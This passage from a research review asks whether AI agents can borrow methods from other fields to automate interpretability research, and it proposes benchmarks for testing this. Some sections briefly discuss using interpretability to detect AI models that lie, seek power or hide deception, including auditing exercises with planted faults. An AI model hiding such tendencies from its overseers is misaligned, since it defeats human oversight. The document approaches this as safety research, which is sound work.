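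Much of the early lead may come from knowing how to set up the work. Kimi K3, which gained the most from its records, produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with them. The speed measure counts an agent's score as zero until its first valid solution. At a score of 80, about what Claude Opus 5 reached by the end, an extra 9.2 minutes out of 30 would add about 25 points, more than Kimi's whole gain of 21.

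Qin and colleagues also gave agents notes from relevant earlier problems, shuffled notes, or no notes. The relevant notes changed where the agents started and how they searched, but did not consistently improve the final result. They conclude that retaining experience and using it well are different abilities. Gick and Holyoak's students also had difficulty using what they had retained.

These problems were short, each agent usually did them only once in each condition, and none involved interpretability. Memory might help more in longer research, where there are more dead ends to avoid. *EverMine* (2026) describes agents that look for trading signals and record failed searches so that later searches can avoid repeating them. Mechanist keeps a file of findings, open questions and unexplored directions between rounds of research. Goodfire, however, called the lack of long-term memory a "crucial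 limitation" and doubted that even the best file of instructions would fix it. Much of what a team knows about a project is in old conversations and abandoned ideas that nobody has written up.

Developers could instead train a model on research runs, which would change its parameters. Wen and colleagues suggest training on their agents' logs. The logs include failures that published papers leave out, so a model could not learn about them from broad reading. Training on examples of successful borrowing has already made models better at finding useful papers in fields they had not trained on. None of the studies of interpretability agents above trained the agents on their own experiments, so it remains unclear whether experience with networks would bring a similar improvement.

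### A test of doing against reading

An experiment could compare the two directly:

1. Researchers train small networks on new tasks. Each network contains a structure that suits some method from another field, and nobody has published the match.
2. One agent, the experimenter, investigates a network for an hour.
3. A second copy of the same model reads the log of those experiments and their results. It runs none of its own, but has as much time to think.
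4. A third copy reads only a short report by the experimenter, and a fourth only a description of the network's task.
5. All four propose methods from other fields, without a list to choose from. People who don't know which agent made a proposal try it out. It succeeds if the method predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs better than standard tools do.

The log should leave out the experimenter's reasoning. Otherwise the second agent would read almost exactly the same text as the experimenter and, because the two have the same parameters, make much the same proposals. For a model that doesn't learn as it works, running an experiment is hardly different from reading a full record of it. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a system with a suitable separation, in which one agent analyses results without seeing the plan or the hypothesis behind them.

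| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The experimenter does best | Choosing experiments and thinking about them along the way adds something that the results alone do not |
| The experimenter and the log reader do equally well, and better than the others | Familiarity matters, but one agent can acquire it for all the rest |
| The report reader does as well as either | A short written description is enough |
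| All four do equally well | Knowing the network's behaviour in detail does not help with borrowing |

The first result would support the recognition view's claim about hands-on work. The third would favour the breadth view, although someone would still have to run the experiments the report is based on.

The test would need about 300 networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 30% of the experimenter's proposals succeeded and 20% of the log reader's did. At the weak-to-strong agents' rate of $22 an hour, 300 hours of investigation would cost $6,600. Building the networks and trying the proposals would probably cost much more.

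The planted matches might also be easier to find than natural ones, because whoever builds the networks has to know the matches beforehand. The result would apply only to models with fixed parameters. To learn whether a model can gain familiarity the way people do, researchers would have to train one copy through its own experiments and another on the written logs, then test both on a network that neither had seen.

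## Testing models on past borrowings they have not seen

Someone has to know a planted match in advance to build it. Past borrowings avoid this problem because the matches arose naturally and researchers have since learned which ones worked. In a retrodiction test, a model gets only what people knew before a past discovery and has to propose that discovery. Suppose a model has read everything up to the end of 2019, including Pearl's paper on mediation, but nothing later. It gets a description of GPT-2's gender bias and has to suggest methods for finding which parts of GPT-2 are responsible. If causal mediation analysis is among its first few suggestions, broad reading was enough for it to notice that match. The model lacked something that reading hadn't supplied if it never suggests the method.

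Nobody seems to have run such a test on the methods that interpretability borrowed. The existing tests cover other research, and most make the task easier than it was for the original scientists.

### Tests on other kinds of research

He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, asked models to predict a paper's main insight from two earlier papers it builds on. They collected about 17,000 examples, using a language model to choose the two "parent" papers for each. Another language model rated how closely the predicted insight matched the real one on a scale from 1 to 10, where 3 or 4 means the answer has the right topic but not the insight, and 5 or 6 means a partial match. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.43, while Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, averaged 4.75.

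The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B by rewarding answers that resembled the real insights, which raised its score to 5.97. The training papers were all about language processing, but the model also improved in every other field tested, including economics and physics. Training a model to combine papers seems to teach a skill that carries over to other fields, as training the retrievers to find useful papers did.

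Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, leave more to the model. It reads the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that a paper cites, without being told which ones matter, and writes five hypotheses about what the paper proposed. Across 643 papers in machine learning and five sciences, 13% of the best model's hypotheses matched. (The share of papers with at least one match could be from 13% to 67%, depending on how the matches are spread.) Four models then reviewed one another's hypotheses and could revise their own. A tournament kept five of the 20 hypotheses for each paper, and 36% of those matched. So models can improve a list of ideas considerably by judging them, without running any experiments. However, the same four models also decided what counted as a match, so shared preferences may have raised the match rate, although no model scored its own hypotheses.

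Another approach is to let models choose their own hypotheses, then compare them with later papers. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for medicine and biology in *DiscoveryRSI*, counting a hypothesis as a success if a later paper offered something useful for developing or testing it. A model they trained on records of earlier research by AI agents succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for OpenAI's models and 2.3% for Claude Opus 5.

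Most of the gap between the trained model and Claude probably comes from the scoring. A hypothesis reached the judge only if its opening text shared at least three words with a later paper. Claude's proposals were very long, and notes about sources and revisions may have filled their opening text. Among the hypotheses that reached the judge, the trained model's succeeded 21% of the time and Claude's 20%. The measure is also lenient, since a later paper can count in a hypothesis's favor by supplying a useful measurement, without proposing anything like the hypothesis.

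Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had several systems write astronomy questions from papers up to 2020, then checked the questions against papers from 2021 to 2026. Later papers took up 96% of the questions that a language model wrote without help, versus 73% of questions from random templates. But they answered only 15% of the model's questions, compared with 39% of those from systems that first organized the published evidence. The model was good at picking topics that astronomers would work on but less good at finding questions they could settle, which is a little like finding surface similarity without structural fit. The exact percentages are unreliable, because two people who labelled the same outcomes hardly agreed (κ = 0.17), but the comparisons between systems held up under three different judges.

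### Keeping the answer out of the model

If a model's training data describes a discovery, the model may reproduce it from memory instead of working it out. *GIANTS* used only papers from before July 2023 for its extra training and later ones for the test. But both Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in 2025, so their original training may have included many of the test papers. Memorization probably didn't help much, because Gemini, which surely memorized more, scored no higher than the small Qwen3 model.

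The cleanest solution is to use papers published after the model's training ended, as *MOOSE-Star* (2026) does with papers from October 2025. On the 236 papers new to all their models, Chen and colleagues still got 31% with the tournament, so memory can't explain most of their result. *InquiTree* (2026), a smaller test, reports that research agents did worse on papers from after their training, though newer papers may also be harder.

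This solution doesn't work for past borrowings in interpretability, because today's models have read about all the well-known ones. Researchers could tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date, but models are bad at this. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that three models succeeded about 82% of the time on questions directly about a later fact, but only 19% when a later event merely affected the answer. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to be in 2020. If it answers 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic. Similarly, a model's proposals for interpretability could be influenced by its knowledge that sparse autoencoders later became popular.

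Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-4o's success on such indirect questions from 51% to 65% by having it restate its cutoff date before answering. Asking it to think step by step lowered the figure to 25%, perhaps because reasoning brought up more of what it was supposed to ignore. This is a problem for a test of borrowing, which requires the model to reason. Models trained to reason did better in the earlier study, but still failed on roughly 30% to 50% of the indirect questions.

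Asking a model about a paper by title, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) does, can catch obvious memorization but not this kind of indirect influence. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) suggests removing a result from a trained model, along with everything that implies it, and then testing whether the model can derive it again. The paper has no experiments, and testing the case of sparse autoencoders this way would require removing a whole literature from the model.

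Another option is to train a model only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931. They propose testing whether it can come up with later inventions such as the helicopter, and mention Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They report no results on inventions. When they gave similar models examples of computer programs, which didn't exist in 1930, the models could write only very simple ones.

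Keeping later text out is also difficult. Talkie knows some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes checking for such leaks by asking the model about events after the cutoff, but this only works if the model can recall events from before it. Talkie is also much weaker than current models. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie's chat version scored 23 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. If Talkie failed to invent the helicopter, that might only show that it isn't very capable.

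*SciTBERT* (2026) covers more useful dates for interpretability, with a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025. The models are trained on papers, patents and web text to fill in missing words, and they can't write proposals. But researchers could train the 2019 model to match problems with papers, using only pairs from before 2020, and see how highly it ranks Pearl's paper for the GPT-2 problem. This would test whether the model notices the fit, with very little risk that it remembered the answer.

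Until somebody builds a capable model with an early training cutoff, successes and failures won't be equally informative. If a current model was trained on accounts of a successful borrowing and still doesn't propose it, that is good evidence that reading isn't enough, but a success proves little. A failure would prove little for a weak model trained only on old text, though a success would be impressive.

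### Questions that contain the answer

A test question can reveal a discovery even to a model with no memory of it. The person writing the question knows which method worked and may include the details that turned out to matter. For example, describing a network's features as sparse and more numerous than its dimensions comes close to naming sparse coding.

The choice of reading material can reveal even more. Whoever picks the two parent papers has already noticed the connection between them, and He-Yueya and colleagues say that they test only how well models combine papers. *ResearchBench* similarly included the papers that had inspired each hypothesis in its list of candidates.

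The reading lists in the *Reconstruction* test are longer, but they still come from the finished paper's bibliography. If the test used the paper that brought mediation analysis to GPT-2, Pearl's work would be on the list. The model would only have to consider that list, rather than the millions of papers the original team could have drawn on. The hint in the radiation experiments narrowed the search in much the same way.

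### When history is a poor marking guide

Most retrodiction tests count a proposal as right if it matches what scientists did next. But scientists may have missed a better idea or not got to it yet. The judge in the *GIANTS* test was told not to count even a "reasonable extension" of the real insight as the same idea. *Hakken* (2026), which describes a system for predicting discoveries, points out that a prediction without support in later papers may just be early, so nobody can safely call it false.

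Checking a model's hypotheses against later papers can take a long time, even in a fast-moving field. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) compared a system's hypotheses on 50 machine-learning topics with later papers and found matches on 36. The median matching paper appeared 399 days after the hypothesis, so a one-year test would have missed more than half of the matches. The delay is a bigger problem for interpretability, where some methods took over a decade to arrive from other fields.

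Testing a model's proposals against later papers can also reward bad ones. Researchers used influence functions to predict the effect of retraining deep networks, and many people cited the work, but the estimates turned out to be unreliable. A model that proposed this borrowing in 2016 would still pass the test. A useful test for interpretability therefore has to include borrowings that misled people and give credit for rejecting them.

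### A test for interpretability

Such a test could work like this:

1. Researchers choose 12 borrowings that worked and 12 that misled. Each item is a method together with a particular use, because one method can supply both kinds. Influence functions, for example, are useful for finding mislabelled training examples.
2. For each successful borrowing, somebody who doesn't know which method it was writes two descriptions of the problem, using only sources from before the borrowing. One gives the raw observation, such as neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The other adds what experiments had already shown about the relations inside the network.
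3. The model suggests ten methods for each description, without a list to choose from.
4. The model then sees all 24 methods with their intended uses and accepts or rejects each one. It also names the assumption most likely to fail, so that researchers can tell a good reason from a lucky guess.
5. Researchers try out any promising suggestions that nobody adopted at the time. This is easier in interpretability than in medicine, because old networks such as GPT-2 still run exactly as they did.

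For the accept-or-reject part, the likelihood ratio is the share of good borrowings that a model accepts divided by the share of bad ones that it accepts. A ratio of 1 means that its acceptance tells you nothing. Here are two imaginary models:

| | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accepted method is good, if 10% of candidates are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 1.1 | 11% |
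| Model B | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 4 | 31% |

Model A would score higher on a test that contained only successes, because it accepts nearly everything. Model B is far more useful even though it misses four good methods, because its acceptance roughly triples the chance that a method is good.

The last column may be too pessimistic about both models, because borrowings that fooled experts should be harder to reject than random pairings.

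With only 12 items of each kind, though, the results would be very imprecise. If a model accepts 8 of 12 good borrowings, the 95% interval for its true acceptance rate is roughly 39% to 86%. If it accepts 2 of 12 bad ones, the interval is about 5% to 45%. Model B's likelihood ratio could be from about 1.1 to 15, so it might be no higher than Model A's apparent ratio. With 48 items of each kind and the same acceptance rates, the range would shrink to about 2 to 8.

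It may be hard to find 48 bad borrowings in interpretability that researchers understand well enough to label. Including other young fields would help, but the results might then be less informative about interpretability. Items that share a method or a source field also aren't fully independent, so these figures would understate the real uncertainty.

### What the results would mean for each view

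The breadth view would gain the most support if a model trained only on text from before the borrowings could suggest the methods that researchers went on to borrow, given only the raw observations. The model would also need to accept many more good borrowings than bad ones. It could rely only on its reading and its ability to reason about what it had read.

If the model succeeded only with the fuller descriptions, that would support the recognition view's claim that someone must first work out which relations hold in the target. It wouldn't show that the same researcher or model must also recognize which method fits them. To test that stronger claim, researchers could compare copies of the model with and without hands-on experience of the old network, as in the test with planted matches. If the recognition view is right, the experienced copy should be clearly better at rejecting bad borrowings.

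The trial view could still be right even if models did poorly on both parts. It requires only that the right method appear somewhere in a long list and that quick experiments then identify it. The 12 bad borrowings would be a hard test of those experiments, because many of these borrowings looked successful when researchers first tried them. For example, ROME's editing results seemed to confirm that causal tracing showed where to edit. If most of the bad borrowings also passed a system's quick experiments, quick trials would not be a safe replacement for recognition.

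Researchers can avoid the memory problem by collecting proposals now and scoring them later. In astronomy, Mao fixed 200 questions on 17 August 2026, to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030. In interpretability, researchers could ask several models to suggest methods that nobody has yet borrowed, record each model's assessment of every suggestion, and then run the experiments themselves instead of waiting for others to take up the ideas.

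## What each view implies for when automated interpretability research arrives

AI systems may soon be able to do interpretability research. They may also soon be dangerous enough that people need it. If the research comes first, people can examine a powerful system before they rely on it.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years, but thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Much of the work was still slow. Researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

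*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* sets out Barez's agenda at Oxford for automating more of interpretability research. If a doctor doubted a model's diagnosis and asked for the reason, an agent would turn the objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals and look for the part responsible. It would then try several ways of editing that part, apply the one that did the least damage elsewhere, and report what it had changed. Barez divides this work into eight research questions and says that the agenda isn't a finished system.

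The proposed agent chooses among tools interpretability researchers already use, such as activation patching. It would have to judge which tool fits a problem but wouldn't have to notice a method in another field.

### When each view expects useful imports

On the breadth view, interpretability should gain useful methods from other fields as soon as somebody asks for them from a model that can reason about what it has read. The analogy prompt that Shen and colleagues tested cost about two cents per problem, so suggestions for 100 open problems in interpretability would cost about $2. Any remaining delay would come from people not asking or not following up the answers. If a year of serious attempts produced no useful methods, that would count heavily against this view.

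On the trial view, borrowing methods from other fields has to wait for reliable tests and enough computing power. Computing power is probably the smaller problem. A hundred four-week tests take nearly eight years one after another but four weeks in parallel, using the same total computation. Running them in parallel doesn't help, though, if the tests accept methods that don't fit. So on this view, researchers can't predict when automated interpretability research will arrive until they have better tests for interpretability.

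The recognition view seems to imply the longest wait, because borrowing methods from other fields would depend on agents that learn from their own experiments. But agents could gain experience of neural networks much faster than a biologist gains experience of cells. Amodei points out that data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. In the *Pando* experiments, a coding agent tried 78 variants of a tool in about 25 hours. A person trying three a week would need six months. An agent can also return to an identical copy of the network after every mistake.

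The agent still has to keep what it learns, which may require developers to train it on records of its research. If that works, the learning could plausibly take months rather than decades, although nobody has shown this for interpretability.

The agent also has to find out when it was wrong. Researchers used influence functions on deep networks for three years before anyone showed how fragile the estimates were. Agents could shorten that delay if some of them looked for such problems. Otherwise, an agent might run a thousand quick experiments that all seemed to confirm a method that didn't fit, and gain mostly false confidence. If a lack of hands-on familiarity limits borrowing, agents will need informative tests to acquire it, so the arrival of automated interpretability research depends on much the same thing under the recognition view as under the trial view.

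### The pace of AI research in late 2026

The best outside evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. As of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, mainly by helping human researchers rather than by working on its own.

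In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count AI as a superhuman researcher roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. METR's report influenced them more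 than any other single source. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November.

Other people who follow the field are less sure. thezvi's later post *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower gains on real work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who worry about extreme risks mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

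By late 2026, about a year and a half of Amodei's five to ten years had passed, which left 3.5 to 8.5. If interpretability research also went twice as fast from then on, the MRI for AI would arrive between about mid-2028 and early 2031. To have it by the end of 2027, researchers would need to work roughly three to eight times as fast. If the AI Futures Project is right, a doubling doesn't seem to be enough, though Amodei's range was only an informal bet.

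A superhuman AI researcher could presumably do interpretability research, but it would also be one of the first systems people badly needed to examine. They would have to decide how far to trust its findings about itself or similar models. Help from weaker systems would be safer to rely on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So there may be a period when models are useful for this research and still fairly safe, but it could be short.

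### Why the speed may not carry over to choosing methods

METR's figure of about two comes from well-specified tasks, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's own warning that an index of easily verified tasks may overstate the real improvement. (METR also said it might understate what is coming, if automation spreads to more of the research.)

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Everyone had the same goal and could measure their progress by the script's running time. A researcher deciding whether a method from statistics suits a language model has no such measure.

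Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding which experiments to run and what to try next. AI 2027's earlier *Takeoff Forecast* similarly defined a "superhuman coder" by its ability to implement experiments, leaving out the work of devising and choosing them. Borrowing a method involves both kinds of work, because adapting the software is engineering, while noticing the method and judging whether it fits are research.

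The slower part limits the whole. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If it takes up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can at most double the output. More generally, if a share c of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If choosing a method and interpreting the results take 30% of the time in an interpretability project, and AI makes the engineering that fills the other 70% ten times faster, the project goes 2.7 times as fast. If the engineering took no time, the project would go 3.3 times as fast. One person in the discussion of Kwa's argument reports testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

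This arithmetic leaves out one benefit of speed. On the trial view, researchers who can test ideas with less time and effort can choose them less carefully, but somebody still has to design the tests. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Interpretability needs new tests at least as much as new methods, so this result matters more here than most benchmark scores. Newsroom America also reports that reinforcement learning, the training behind recent gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

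The AI Futures Project expects judgement to improve alongside other abilities. One of its simpler models extrapolates "research taste" in a straight line and forecasts a superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027. In a fuller model adjusted to match METR's estimate, AI had usually reached the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Fable's result on the TASTE benchmark suggests a lower level, but that test was small, and companies have stronger unreleased models.

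Taste in one kind of research may not carry over to another, though. A researcher trying to make a model more capable can check benchmark scores to see whether an idea worked. Developers could train an AI on many ideas tested this way before they had comparable feedback for interpretability. If so, AI would speed up work on making models more capable more than it sped up interpretability, which would fall further behind.

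People can make some of these judgements in the meantime, since most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI that assists researchers. A human expert who spent ten minutes on each of the 107 candidates that the first imaginary judge passed would finish in about 18 hours. Experts make mistakes too and would still have to test whatever they chose, but their partnership with AI can be useful before research is fully automated.

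### Whether borrowing holds the field back

All of this assumes that interpretability needs more methods from other fields. Amodei's short history gives some reason to doubt that, because much of the progress it describes came from ideas developed within the field or from applying existing methods to larger models. Researchers first found meaningful neurons in image networks and worked out how they were connected. They then developed mathematics and software for language models, found millions of features, used AI to label them, and began tracing circuits.

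But in the same history, superposition blocked progress "for a while", in Amodei's words, until researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. That one borrowed method therefore made much of the later work possible, although Sharkey estimates that the Conjecture team's early start on it saved four months at most. Nobody can make a similar estimate for useful methods that no one has thought to borrow.

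The formula for the speedup from faster coding also applies here. If a quarter of the remaining time in interpretability research would be spent waiting for methods from other fields, a perfect system for finding those methods would make the field only a third faster.

Some researchers hope to avoid choosing methods. Barez describes a "bitter lesson" approach, in which researchers train large systems to interpret networks and let those systems discover what matters. One such system, Predictive Concept Decoders, is trained on about 100 million words and word fragments of web text. It reduces a model's activations to 16 concepts and predicts the model's behaviour from those alone. Another, Activation Oracles, is trained on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. If this approach succeeds, progress will depend mostly on data and computing power, and borrowing will matter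 less.

Barez supports scaling but asks what counts as a right answer. A system that learns to predict accurately might still give explanations that sound correct but don't help an expert catch a mistake. The people who train it must also decide whether its performance on familiar questions is evidence of how well it handles rare ones, such as whether a model is hiding something. They no longer have to notice a suitable method, but they still have to judge whether the one they have is valid. The same is true of any method researchers invent within the field. So the objection is quite strong against the idea that noticing distant matches holds interpretability back, but much weaker against the idea that judging fit does.

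How much the remaining limit matters depends on what researchers want. Those with pragmatic aims can settle for tools that help with particular problems. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team put a fault into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Planted faults give agents a clear target, and researchers could make thousands of them, so automation could begin here without much progress in judgement. Researchers can also measure Barez's criterion, which is whether an explanation helps an expert spot an error. A pragmatic researcher can therefore answer that partial tools may arrive in time and that each one helps, although planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves.

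More ambitious researchers want an account complete enough to rule out hidden deception, and partial tools don't provide that. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 1,900 years to examine a billion, so ambitious researchers need automation even more than pragmatic ones do. They also need a method that finds the network's own features, which sparse autoencoders have not reliably done. If that method has to come from another field, the limits on borrowing matter a great deal to them.

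The ambitious researchers' other option is to gain time. Amodei argued that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead over China, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.
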